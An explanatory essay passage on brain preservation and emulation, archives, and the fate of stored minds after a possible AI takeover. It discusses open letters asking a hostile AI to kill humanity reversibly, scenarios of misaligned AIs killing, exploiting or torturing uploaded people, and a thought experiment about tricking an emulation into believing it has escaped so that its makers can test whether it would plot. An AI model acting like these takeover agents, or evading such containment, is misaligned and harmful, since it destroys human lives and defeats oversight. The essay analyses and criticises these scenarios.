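A brain scan would leave far fewer gaps than a set of emails, if a brain's structure holds a person's memories and the scan captures them. The best evidence comes from research on preserving the brains of people who have just died. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying*, a case report from September 2026, describes the current methods. Technicians can cool a brain below −130 °C so that its tissue turns into a kind of glass, use aldehydes to bind its molecules into a gel, or do both. They hope later technology will read the structure and restore its function.

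If doctors could instead repair and restart the preserved brain, Chalmers thinks it would be natural to compare the patient to someone waking from a coma, and there would be none of the puzzles about copies that an upload of the same brain would raise.

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of neuroscientists on how much a preserved brain would retain. The survey invited researchers who had published on the physical traces of memory, and scientists listed in the programmes of a large computational neuroscience conference. About 12 per cent of the memory researchers and 7 per cent of the conference group replied, 312 people in all.

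Respondents imagined an animal's brain preserved under ideal conditions with aldehydes and cold. Their median estimate was a 41 per cent chance that it would retain enough information for someone to decode "at least some" long-term memories. Few answers were near the median, and most clustered around 10 or 75 per cent. The memory researchers' median was 30 per cent and the conference group's was 50 per cent, but the difference could be due to chance.

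Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked about the much harder task of building an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memories in its behaviour. The median answer was 40 per cent if scientists had only the preserved brain and general knowledge of the species. It rose to 62 per cent if they had also recorded the activity of that animal's brain cells beforehand. An AI that studied people's brains while they were alive might therefore have a better chance of bringing them back than one that scanned corpses.

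About 70 per cent of the neuroscientists agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections. But they didn't agree on how detailed a scan would need to be. A majority thought that reading out a memory would require the types and positions of at least some individual molecules, far more detail than a wiring diagram contains. In their comments, some respondents called their own answers "wild speculation".

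Doctors were more sceptical. In October 2025, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 334 American physicians through an online platform for medical professionals. The researchers described an elderly patient whose brain technicians had preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, and whose tissue samples showed an intact structure down to the connections between neurons. The median physician gave a 25.5 per cent chance that the brain still held much of the information behind memory and personality, so that revival might one day be possible. When asked more generally whether preservation could ever lead to revival, 28 per cent of the physicians found the idea plausible and 47 per cent implausible.

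In August 2026, one of the researchers summarised the surveys as a 40 per cent chance that a well-preserved brain would retain its long-term memories and a 25 per cent chance that the patient could ever potentially be revived. Both summaries are a little generous. The neuroscientists estimated the chance of recovering some memories, possibly very few. The doctors judged whether enough information remained for revival to be possible, not whether anyone would develop the technology or choose to use it. The researchers aren't neutral either. One works for a foundation devoted to preservation, and another has written a book on why humanity should abolish death.

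They compare the doctors' figure with the survival rates of emergency treatments. For example, 22 per cent of people resuscitated after a cardiac arrest outside hospital survive to hospital admission. They acknowledge that the uncertainty is different in kind. Resuscitation works for some patients and not others, but preservation will fail for every patient if it destroys something essential to memory. Scanning will likewise fail for everyone in an AI's memory bank whose scan misses the same thing.

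### How far brain emulation has got

The most complete brain maps so far come from fruit flies. In October 2024, the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections. In September 2026, Google and its partners released a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system that covers about 166,000 neurons (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many.

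A map of the brain alone also leaves out the body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* covers a June 2026 study that traced how a fly's central nervous system interacts with the rest of its body. The study found that local circuits work together to coordinate behaviour, which challenges the idea that control is centralised. If human bodies matter in a similar way, a scan of Joan's brain might miss part of what she needs to sing.

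Researchers have also begun to run models based on these maps. An early simulation of a whole fly brain partly reproduced how flies feed. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected a brain model to a simulated fly body, so that the body's senses fed the model and the model's output moved the body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the model has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The company's co-founder announced that the emulated brain's own circuits had produced several distinct behaviours. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the fly more cautiously, as "still very much a work-in-progress". After reading that account, participants in a forum discussion, including Braathen in *Trym Braathen's quick takes*, concluded that it was not a whole brain emulation.

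Even a perfect virtual fly would not settle the main question about Joan. Feeding is an instinct that almost any fly's brain would produce. To show that a scan can preserve an individual, researchers would have to train an animal, scan its brain, and find that the emulation remembered something the animal had learned but its untrained siblings had not. No fly model has yet passed such a test. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that engineers quickly connected models based on the male fly map to the video game *Doom*, but this doesn't test whether a scan preserves memories, because no fly had any memories of the game.

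ISPR's *Researchers upload model of fly's brain to Matrix* (2026) reports that Eon aims to emulate a mouse next, and eventually to build an emulation on a human scale. The median forecasts of the neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 gave an even chance of emulating a tiny worm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125, with a one-in-ten chance of a human by 2075.

Brain emulation is also a very small field. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on it directly. A superintelligence could do the work of many more people and might make progress far faster than these forecasts, but it could not recover memories that a scan had never captured.

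### Is a paused emulation dead?

Suppose all of this works, and an AI has paused an emulation of Joan that is conscious when it runs and really is her. In an online discussion of AI takeover, one commenter argued that people in this state are effectively dead, because the AI would restart them only if it had a reason to. The commenter's example of a reason was meeting an alien AI that valued biological minds, which the commenter thought very unlikely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, agreed that a paused upload counts as a death if nobody ever restarts it. But he expects an AI to run the uploads it had made if it had any motive to do so, because running a few would take a tiny amount of resources on a cosmic scale.

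If Greenblatt is right, whether Joan is dead today depends on what somebody does in the future, which sounds odd. Alternatively, a coma patient who never wakes is alive until the body fails, so perhaps Joan is alive until someone wipes the file. In that case, the AI kills her if it wipes the file. But if a pause without a restart is a death, the AI has killed her even if it keeps the file for ever.

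The choice of description makes no difference to Joan. Either way, her last experience is asking where Alan is, and she never hears the answer. She has more reason to care about how likely a restart is than about what her condition is called.

Nate Soares concedes that the traditional concept of death "gets dodgy" if the AI sells several copies of a person, or if the buyers wait billions of years to run one or distort the person's mind before restoring it. Parfit's relation R fits that last case better than a choice between alive and dead, because it can hold in degrees. Most of Joan would have come back if the buyers removed her temper, but hardly any of her would if they kept only her singing voice and gave her a new past.

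### Asking an AI to kill reversibly

In *Message to Any Future AI*, Alexey Turchin (2021) asks for storage as a last resort. The paper is an open letter to AI systems that might one day read it, especially unfriendly ones, and most of it gives reasons to keep humans alive. Near the end, under the heading "Kill us in a reversible way", Turchin recommends that an AI that must kill humanity anyway should freeze people's brains, or at least scan them and keep the information almost for ever, so that it can reconstruct the people if circumstances change. He adds that it should wait as long as it can and make the killing instant and painless.

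Turchin appeals to the AI's own interests, arguing that killing people permanently closes off options and that the AI may later find new uses for humans. He estimates a chance of around 1 per cent that a message like his would make an unsafe AI safe.

Turchin's request that an AI scan everyone makes sense only if a restored person is the person who died. If the pessimists about uploading are right that they are different people, the AI would irreversibly kill everyone it scanned and keep only detailed descriptions of them. Freezing the brains would be safer, since the originals might still be restarted. An AI that revives people because they are useful to it may also not treat them well.

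### Preservation as an alternative to rushing

About 170,000 people die every day, and some supporters of fast AI development say that every delay means more deaths, because a superintelligence might cure ageing and disease. The researcher who summarised the surveys in August 2026 did so to argue that dying people would have less reason to gamble on a dangerous technology arriving in time if they could preserve their brains instead.

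Nick Bostrom had worked through a simple version of that gamble in February 2026. He assumed that the average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence and would live for about 1,400 years with safe superintelligence. If *p* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, rushing gives an expected 1,400 × (1 − *p*) years. This exceeds 40 years as long as *p* is below about 97 per cent, so a person who cared only about lifespan should accept any risk below that level.

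Preservation raises the value of waiting. Let *q* be the probability that a person who waits, dies and goes into storage eventually wakes to the same long life. Waiting is worth roughly 40 + 1,400 × *q* years, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 per cent to about 97 per cent minus *q*. With the doctors' 25 per cent as *q*, it falls to 72 per cent, which is a large reduction, but the gambler would still accept terrible odds. The true value of *q* is probably lower, because the doctors assumed ideal preservation and did not estimate whether anyone would carry out a revival. Someone who thinks that uploading is death should also exclude revivals by uploading from *q*.

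The argument is stronger against a short delay than against never building superintelligence. More than 60 million people die each year. If all of them were stored in ideal condition and a quarter later returned, a year's delay would result in about 45 million permanent deaths instead of 60 million. The safety work done in that year might also lower the risk for everyone else.

The researcher doubts that fear of death mainly drives the AI companies, and thinks money and power are likelier motives. But "people are dying" is an easier reason to defend in public, and widespread preservation would weaken it. Widespread preservation is a long way off, since the world's preservation organisations have so far stored only several hundred people.

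## The case that records are worth keeping even if nobody is revived

Even if nobody ever revives Joan Pritchard, the recording of her choir might be worth keeping. Someone might learn from it or enjoy it. It might be a good thing for the world to contain, as many people think a cathedral is. Joan might also have wanted something of herself to last. Someone who believes that a scan doesn't preserve the person can accept all of these reasons, because none of them depends on a theory of personal identity.

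### Records that somebody can use

In *Post-ASI Archaeology*, the blogger queelius describes keeping a personal archive for a future superintelligence to consult. The archive includes dead ends and reasoning failures as well as finished work. Queelius doesn't expect the AI to love or mourn humans, but thinks it might search their records to find out why it behaves as it does. For example, it might notice that it prefers elegant proofs to brute-force ones, and trace the preference to the mathematicians whose work it learned from.

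Usefulness protects records poorly, though. A reader who wants only information can discard the source after extracting it. Joan's forty emails about the house would be among the first records deleted, since thousands of other family quarrels contain much the same information. The archive's value also depends on what the reader does with the knowledge. If an AI feels nothing and uses human science only to build more datacentres, the archive is valuable to it roughly as oil is valuable to an engine.

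People who design archives usually intend them for human readers. The librarian Heath Rezabek (2013) proposed a series of installations called Vessels to help civilisation recover from a catastrophe. Each would hold frozen biological samples, along with physical and digital records of science and culture. Rezabek planned to survey ways of making the records last, including DNA, fused quartz and the Rosetta Disk, a project of the Long Now Foundation. He didn't set a lifespan for a Vessel, but he was also working on the first collection for a library that the foundation plans to keep for 10,000 years.

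A Vessel would serve visitors in an outer ring of learning laboratories and researchers further in, next to the archive. After a disaster, survivors could start again from the sealed laboratories.

One reader of the proposal doubted that they could. Engineers who tried to write down experts' skills for computers had found that much of the skill escaped the written rules, and higher animals need living parents. Rezabek answered that nobody would know until people seriously tried. But even a perfect Vessel would need survivors to use it, and if an AI takeover killed everyone, only the AI would be left to open it.

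### Conserving what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something better could replace it. He objects to treating valuable things as mere containers of value, to be swapped whenever something else would hold more.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the idea with Michelangelo's *David*. They imagine that Michelangelo carved it from a unique material and later realised he could destroy it and use the material for an even more beautiful statue of Eve. On Cohen's view, he should leave *David* alone because it is valuable as the particular thing it is, which Cohen calls particular value. Cohen also recognises personal value, which a thing has because of its relation to someone. For example, a bride may keep her wedding dress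 even if she could replace it with a finer one.

By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that could write better music than Bach would still have a reason not to delete Bach to make room for it. The reason is not absolute. Bader (2013), in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, expresses it as an inequality. If *x* is the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement and Δ(*x*) the extra weight that the existing thing has as a particular, the replacement is justified only if

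*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*).

Suppose an archive of human music is worth 100 units and has an extra weight of 20. An AI should not replace it with new music worth 110, but may replace it with new music worth 130.

Bader objects to giving existing things extra weight. Once the new music exists, it gets extra weight too. If that is also 20, the music counts for 130 instead of 110, while the lost archive counted for only 120. So one should regret the replacement beforehand and welcome it afterwards. Bader thinks it would be better to say that existing things have a status others must respect than to add to their value. For an archive, that would be closer to a duty not to destroy it.

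An archive can satisfy Cohen's principle only for the things it contains. It can keep a manuscript, but a file that describes every atom of *David* is not *David*. Institutions are even harder to preserve this way. Cohen wanted All Souls College in Oxford to keep its character while allowing some change, and a complete set of its minutes would not be the college. He also thought human beings should be preserved both because they have a distinctive kind of value and because "they are us", but genomes and brain scans are not human beings. An AI that killed everyone and kept the libraries would violate Cohen's principle on an enormous scale, though it would follow the principle for the things it kept.

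Admirable AI successors would not satisfy the principle either, at least if they came at humanity's expense. They would be the statue of Eve.

Pugh and colleagues add that personal value usually gives a stronger reason for conservation than particular value, because it tends to grow out of a shared history. They think destroying *David*, which people have admired for centuries, would be much worse than destroying an equally good statue finished that morning. This weakens the case for a memory bank if no humans are left, because nobody remains for whom the records are "us". Only particular value would then be a reason to keep them, unless the AI can also claim a share in human history.

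### Being remembered

Most people care about what happens after they die, and an archive might give them some of what they want. In *The Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean the lives other people continue to live after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Few would be indifferent to this, although none would experience the collision, so people care about more than their own experiences.

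The asteroid would also kill people's loved ones, which might fully explain their reaction. To rule out that explanation, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile but nobody has to die early. He expects apathy and despair to be widespread in such a world, even if robots looked after the last generation in old age. Yet hardly anyone considers it a catastrophe that everyone now alive will die. He concludes that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival.

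Scheffler admits that he is speculating. His evidence is a novel and his readers' guesses about how they would feel. Some philosophers reply that the last generation could still find enough worthwhile things to do, though that generation would have good reason to mourn. But if Scheffler is even partly right, many present activities depend on what comes later, and an archive could support only a few of them.

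| What a person wants now | What it requires after their death | Would an archive be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| To help find a cure for cancer | Patients who benefit | No |
| To write a novel that lasts | Readers who can appreciate it | Only if such a reader opens it |
| To keep a choir or a religion going | New members | No |
| To be remembered | Somebody who cares about them | Only if a reader comes to care |
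| To be free of severe pain | Nothing | It makes no difference |

Scheffler describes traditions as practices that people organise to preserve what they value beyond a single lifetime. Communities have to keep these traditions going. A recording preserves how a choir sounded one evening, but the choir continues only if new singers join.

An archive seems well suited to keeping people remembered, though it may comfort them less than the prospect of being remembered by friends. Scheffler notes that many people seem to feel that being "gone" really consists in being forgotten. He doesn't try to show that this is rational, but he sees no obvious mistake in it. If friends will outlive you and think of you, the future is like "a party one had to leave early". Joan might find much more comfort in the thought of the other altos telling stories about her in the pub than in the thought of a file about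 her in a datacentre.

According to Scheffler, people want to be remembered "at least for a while", mainly by people who knew them. A memory bank may keep Joan's details for a billion years, but whoever keeps them never met her and may not care about her.

A promise of remembrance isn't enough on its own. Scheffler imagines a drug that would make people believe, falsely, that humanity had a future. He thinks they would not consider the drug as good as an actual future, because they want their activities to matter, not just to seem to matter. Likewise, if Joan agreed to be recorded because she hoped that someone would care about her, an archive that nobody opened would not give her what she wanted, even if the promise had reassured her.

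Scheffler also asks whether a new species of nonhuman persons could take humanity's place. He thinks it might be some consolation, depending on what the species was like and how its history related to ours. But he doubts it would seem as good as human survival, partly because people would find it hard to imagine a place for themselves in its world.

### AIs as humanity's children

Supporters of succession think that AIs could be much closer relatives than that. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early statement of this view in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that humans depend on a growing body of cultural information stored outside their genes, in brains, libraries and computers. Culture still needs biological humans, but machines do more of the work of maintaining it every year. He predicted that machines would eventually be able to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves.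 Culture would then pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, completing what he called a "genetic takeover".

Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) defends the same conclusion by defining a person's "genes" as whatever in them shapes their own behaviour and that of their descendants. By this definition, most human "genes" have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. People are now giving AIs tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, music and liberty, and those AIs will tend to pass them on to the AIs they help build. The essay concludes that AIs "are your descendants".

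On this view, records are worth keeping because humanity's heirs can build on them. *Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory* (2022) proposes an AI "ark" that would maintain itself without people, protect all the digital information humans had made, and continue their work in science and the arts. The paper ranks human progress above humanity itself ("Humanity is merely the bathwater; our progress is the baby") and says the ark "would effectively be our child, remembering everything about us".

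Other supporters care more about how good the successors are than about what they inherit. Torres (2025) quotes several of them in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* to attack their views. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, hopes for a "Worthy Successor" so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it rule in humanity's place. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues that if the same resources could give artificial creatures better lives than humans, people should eventually choose artificial children. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton told an audience that superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good" and called AI "the inevitable next step in the development of the universe".

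Torres objects that some people who say they oppose human extinction oppose only "final extinction", in which humanity dies out and leaves no successors. They can accept "terminal extinction", in which *Homo sapiens* dies out, provided that something worthy replaces it. But people who openly accept this, as Shiller does, are not hiding their view, so the remaining question is whether the replacement would be worth the loss of *Homo sapiens*.

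The case for succession also depends on whether the AIs inherit human culture. Quillette's essay moves quickly from AIs that express human values to AIs that hold them. An AI trained on human writing could produce a moving speech about friendship without caring about friends. The AI in *AI 2027* also learned from humans, but it ended up with the goals of pursuing research, knowledge and resources. An AI like that might keep every recorded love song without sharing the values of the people who wrote them, which would make it a poor heir.

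Both archives and succession come up in public debate, though not often. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (*Why They Disagree*, 2026) used AI models to extract the arguments about AI that guests made in 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. They found two guests who argued that AI could reduce the risk of extinction by spreading life to other planets. According to the models' summary, missions led by AI could also carry a "time capsule" of DNA and human knowledge into space, so that some trace of humanity would remain if everyone on Earth died. Four guests thought that machines could carry life and a human legacy beyond Earth even if biological humans died.

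The models classed those arguments as optimistic. They classed as pessimistic the view of six guests who expected AI to make humans obsolete and become a successor species. The optimistic and pessimistic arguments describe futures that overlap a good deal, so whether such a future sounds hopeful depends partly on whether the listener counts a legacy as survival. The numbers show only who raised each argument on one podcast, and Koçak and colleagues did not judge whether the arguments were sound.

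### If nobody ever opens the archive

Stored records might never have a reader who cares about them. If the AI in charge feels nothing and maintains the files without ever opening them, it is hard to see what good they do. In Koçak and colleagues' collection, two guests argued that value may depend on consciousness, so that a world without any conscious minds would be worthless. If so, keeping records in such a world would not make it any better.

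Quigley (2024) argues in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* that we have reason to conserve things because people are attached to them. People become attached to things that are part of their lives, and breaking an attachment is painful. On this account, the reason to keep Joan's recording is strong while her friends are alive, but it seems to disappear when the last person who cares about it dies.

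Cohen could reply that particular value doesn't depend on anybody's attitude. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that even people who judge actions only by their consequences can treat historical significance as valuable for its own sake. If they do, the records of the species that built a superintelligence would surely count as historically significant. Perhaps many people would rather a dead universe contained the works of Bach than a blank disk, but they make that choice while alive, and their fondness for Bach may influence some of them.

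A better reply is that nobody can be sure in advance that an archive will go unread, even if an unread archive might be worthless. An alien civilisation might find it, or the AI's goals might change. The AI might also grow new humans from the stored genomes, and the archive would then be their history. If *r* is the chance that a reader who cares will one day open the archive, and *W* is its value to that reader, then keeping it has an expected value of *r* × *W*, minus the cost of storage. Erasing it reduces *r* to zero. Even a small chance could justify the cost of storage, as long as the readers are likely to do more good than harm with what they find.

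This reply makes it important that a stranger could understand the records. Joan's recording, for example, would probably need a note explaining what a choir was. Queelius worries about building "a mausoleum in a format no one will ever parse", and compares today's computer code to Linear A, an ancient script nobody can read. The best precautions queelius can suggest are to keep copies in several open formats and write down the reasons for decisions as well as the results.

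## The case that being stored could be worse than being erased

A scan of Joan Pritchard's brain is more dangerous to leave behind than a recording of her choir, which feels nothing when it is played. If running the scan would bring Joan back, it could also hurt her, and she would have no control over who ran it or why. Someone who thinks the emulation would be a new person has less reason to fear for Joan, but the new person could suffer just as much. Only people who are sure that emulations can't be conscious can ignore this danger.

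### What the holder of a scan can do

A file is easy to copy, and copying leaves no mark on the original. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, the Oxford philosopher Anders Sandberg (2014) points out that anyone with access to the computer running an emulated person could erase or alter that person, or illicitly copy them without their noticing. So even if Joan persuaded one holder to delete her, she could not be sure that nobody else had a copy.

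The holder can run many copies at once, or restart one repeatedly from the same moment. Each restart erases Joan's memory of the interrogator's earlier tricks, so she can't gradually learn them as a living prisoner would. The interrogator could try ten thousand ways of persuading her and record the one that worked. If none did, he could edit her to be less stubborn. A living victim eventually dies, but the holder of an emulation can restore her from a backup and continue for as long as the computer has power.

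A stored person could suffer even if no one meant to be cruel. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from thousands of volunteers' brain scans and wants to make sure she isn't dangerous. Emma first goes through the equivalent of millions of years of trial and error, part of it in a state like dreaming or psychosis, because the early versions of her don't work properly. The company then often tricks her into believing she has escaped into the real world and watches what she does. If she chooses badly, it wipes her memory, adjusts her and tests her again. It also wipes her memory regularly when she behaves well, in case she starts to plot.

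An AI that sincerely wanted to revive Joan might have to do something similar. Someone has to be first, and the early attempts may go wrong. In an interview with Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg warned that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations, and that their makers would have a duty to look after them. He was unsure whether the makers could store such an emulation and try to make a better one.

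The best-known picture of a stored mind at work is "Lena", a short story by qntm written as an encyclopedia article about the first brain scan, MMAcevedo. As Mercator (2023) explains in *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective*, the article follows the scan from its rise in popularity in 2031 to its overuse and eventual obsolescence. People run copies of it for jobs such as driving and warehouse work, and the article describes in a flat, technical tone how long the copies stay docile.

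A reader in the online discussion *Lena by qntm (2021)* found it odd that users in the story have to win the scan's cooperation every time they start it, when they could do this once and save the result. The reader took this as a sign that the story is a parable about slavery and labour rights, and pointed out that qntm later wrote that it "isn't about uploading". "Lena" therefore has no weight as a forecast. But the reader's shortcut would work on a real emulation, and would give the holder a worker who was always in the same cooperative mood and always starting her first day of work.

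Freezing a brain instead of scanning it offers only limited protection, because whoever has the brain can scan it later. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) reports a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains. On average, they gave a 62 per cent chance that emulation, which turns the patient into a file, would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025. They gave repairing the original cells only a 23 per cent chance.

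### Suffering and deletion

Sandberg told Live Science that a suffering emulation of a human is "as bad as a human suffering". Nobody can yet show that software feels pain, but he thinks people should be cautious. BioEdge quotes his rule that people should assume any emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. If an experimenter should not pinch a mouse's tail out of cruelty, he should not pinch an emulated mouse's either.

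Ideas about death are harder to apply to emulations. Sandberg thinks death is usually bad for several connected reasons, including the suffering it may involve and the irreversible end of someone's experience and identity. With emulations, one of these harms can occur without the others. If somebody destroys an emulation and restores it from last week's backup, it loses only a week of memories, which he calls a "partial death". He leaves open whether an emulated person may volunteer for a painful or lethal experiment on the understanding that a backup will replace the copy that suffers.

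Restoring the backup would spare Joan the memory of the experiment, but the copy would still have gone through it. A holder who believed that the reset made everything all right could repeat the experiment indefinitely with a clear conscience.

It also matters whether a thousand identical copies in pain are worse than one. If all the copies have exactly the same experience, perhaps there is only one experience, occurring in a thousand places. One reason to reject this idea is that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain probably occurs somewhere already. Torturing someone would then only duplicate existing pain, and so would never make the world worse. *Replication Ethics* (2017) discusses the related question of how much moral weight several emulations of one brain should have, and connects it with the value people place on diversity in a population.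 In practice, copies of Joan doing different jobs would soon have different experiences, so the holder could not excuse their suffering as a single experience.

In a talk reported in io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg also worried about emulations who have formal rights but lead lives "not worth experiencing" or can't express their wishes. He asked whether one should pull the plug on them or store them indefinitely. Storage seems kinder because it stops the suffering without destroying the person, but it protects them only until someone restarts them.

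### Is there really nothing to lose?

The usual argument for having one's brain preserved is that it can't make things worse. Robert Ettinger, the physics teacher who first seriously proposed freezing the dead, wrote in 1964 that "the freezer is more attractive than the grave". He argued that the frozen would at worst stay dead, as they would have anyway, and with luck would wake in a wonderful future. If they disliked it, they could kill themselves or be frozen again.

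The philosopher Daniel Story (2024), in *Cryonics*, replies that they might not be able to. He defines a Trap Situation as one in which a person's life has permanently stopped being worth living, but they can't end it. In one of his examples, future humans or a superintelligent AI revive someone and keep them alive for agonising research, because a person from the past is a rare source of information. In another, a company uploads someone to a virtual world running at 10,000 times normal speed, and doesn't let its profitable residents delete themselves. The world lasts 50 years, which the resident experiences as 500,000 years of unbearable boredom.

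Good intentions might not prevent this. Story points out that a virtual world could forbid suicide for sensible reasons that suit nearly all its residents, but the ban could trap a revived person who is very different from the rest.

Story doesn't put a probability on any of these outcomes, but a realistic possibility of a trap is enough to refute the claim that preservation has no downside. He allows that preservation could still be a risk worth taking, though he doubts anyone can currently show that it is.

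Even a comfortable emulation would be unusually dependent on others. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) borrows a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, under which one person is vulnerable to another if they need something to flourish, can get it only from the other, and the other is free to withhold it. Vulnerability is less extreme if there are several independent providers, if the thing is less important, or if rules limit the provider's freedom. None of these would apply to an emulation under a ruling superintelligence, which would depend on the AI for its whole world, have no other provider, and be protected by no law the AI had to obey.

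Chomanski thinks that whether it is wrong to create an emulated person depends on how those with power over that person are likely to use it, not on the person's dependence alone. He imagines a genie offering a man called Balthasar the chance to turn a frozen embryo into a person with good prospects. The person will carry an implant that lets Balthasar change their moods and personality, or kill them. Balthasar may accept if everyone in his world reliably acts justly, but he must refuse if people there enjoy hurting each other.

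The real world is somewhere in between, and Chomanski doubts that a single official protector would be reliable there, since it would have the same temptations as everyone else. He would rather let emulations pay competing protection agencies, or move between competing governments, so that they could leave a bad one. This might work in a society with many independent powers. After an AI takeover there is only one power, and it would have little need for Joan's business.

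### Asking an AI to keep humanity

The risk of a bad revival also counts against public appeals for future AIs to preserve humanity, such as Turchin's request that an AI kill people reversibly. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, 2023), an open letter by the economist James Miller and three co-authors, also asks an AI that is determined to kill everyone to make sure it can bring people back. Like Turchin, the letter argues that humans may prove useful to an unfriendly AI, and it adds that any aliens the AI met might trust it more if it had treated humans well.

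One reader of the letter was disturbed that such arguments might reduce the risk of extinction only by raising the risk of enormous suffering, because they give the AI reasons to keep humans but not to make their lives worth living. The reader wasn't confident that the letter would change either risk much. Another reader, answering as an AI that cared nothing for humans, said it would probably keep them in some form until it was sure they were useless.

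Miller and his co-authors ask for decent conditions, arguing that a superintelligence would need very few resources to keep humans at today's standard of living and that humans would keep producing training data in return. But an AI could accept their argument that humans may be useful and ignore the request about living standards. It might find that a scan takes fewer resources to keep than a person and is easier to get data from. The objection is weaker against an appeal that asks for humans to be free and well, or for nothing at all.

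### A worked example

Suppose Joan has a scan and can have it erased before a takeover. Erasure counts as zero, each good year of life as +1 and each bad year as −1. The probabilities below are invented.

- There is a 20 per cent chance that the AI revives her decently, for 1,000 good years.
- There is a 1 per cent chance that it runs her in a trap like Story's, for 500,000 bad years.
- There is a 79 per cent chance that it never runs her, which is worth the same to her as erasure.

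The expected value of keeping the scan is then

0.20 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 500,000 = 200 − 5,000 = −4,800.

Joan should have the scan erased, even though a decent revival is twenty times as likely as a trap. Changing a single assumption reverses this conclusion.

| Assumption changed | Good years expected | Bad years expected | Value of keeping the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 5,000 | −4,800 |
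| The trap lasts only 1,000 years | 200 | 10 | +190 |
| A decent revival also lasts 500,000 years | 100,000 | 5,000 | +95,000 |
| The chance of a trap is 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 50 | +150 |

The example depends mainly on the assumption that the bad outcome is 500 times as bad as the good one is good. If a decent revival is twenty times as likely as a bad one, erasure is better only if that ratio is more than twenty. The ratio might be large because a trapped Joan couldn't stop when she had had enough, as a well-treated Joan could. A holder could also run thousands of trapped copies, each with as good a claim to be Joan as the others. But a kind AI could also let her live for 500,000 years, or make as many happy copies as she wanted, which would remove the difference.

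Counting a bad year as −1 is also too simple. Many people would refuse a year of torture followed by a year of happiness, and some would refuse it however many happy years followed. If no amount of happiness can make up for torture, any real chance of a trap that involves torture is a decisive reason to prefer erasure. People who think very small chances of enormous outcomes shouldn't rule their decisions will resist this conclusion, but they should be equally suspicious of Ettinger, who thought the prize so enormous that "even slender odds would be worth embracing".

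With the other figures unchanged, the break-even chance of a trap is 0.04 per cent, or 1 in 2,500. Nobody knows whether the real chance is higher or lower.

### Why an AI might not bother

A misaligned AI is unlikely to hate anyone. If it doesn't care about humans, it will probably prefer to use their storage space for something else. If it needs workers, it can design minds that are better at the work than a stored human and don't object to it. On this view, most of the danger in "Lena" comes from human customers who have no better software. One respondent to the biostasis survey expected "AI dominance" but did not expect it to include any revivals, good or bad.

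This reply makes torture for its own sake, or for labour, seem improbable. It is weaker against the worry that an AI would use stored people for research, because new minds can't show it what actual humans were like. In *AI 2027*, the robots scan the dead for "future study" as well as for revival. A superintelligence might learn everything it wanted from the file alone, but the obvious way to find out how Joan reacts to bad news is to wake her up and give her bad news. An AI whose makers had almost succeeded in giving it human values might be more dangerous still, because it would care what happened to people but want the wrong things for them. It might, for example, have learned the common human wish to see wrongdoers punished. People who took control of an AI could also have that wish, or could be cruel.

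Another reply is that fear of a trap is also an argument against staying alive. A hostile AI that took over could scan living people by force, so refusing storage would protect Joan only if she died and her brain decayed before the takeover. The fear also counts against any medicine that might keep her alive until then. But most people accept a small chance of a terrible future in exchange for a good chance of more ordinary life now. A scan that nobody runs until after the takeover would give Joan no such years, so for her the comparison is between the revival and nothing.

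Erasure rules out every good outcome along with the bad ones. If the AI turned out to be kind, Joan would miss the thousand years and the telephone call to Alan, and nobody could undo the erasure. But keeping the scan may be just as irreversible for her, since after a takeover only the AI could delete it.

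## Would a superintelligence keep records, living people or neither?

Joan Pritchard has reason to hope for or fear storage only if an AI would choose to store her. An AI that had taken over could keep her alive, keep a record of her, or use her atoms for something else. People who argue about this mostly agree that an AI with all the power and no motive to keep humans would kill everyone, probably as a side effect of covering the Earth with industry. They disagree about how likely the AI is to have such a motive and whether a weak one would be enough.

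### Slight concern for humans

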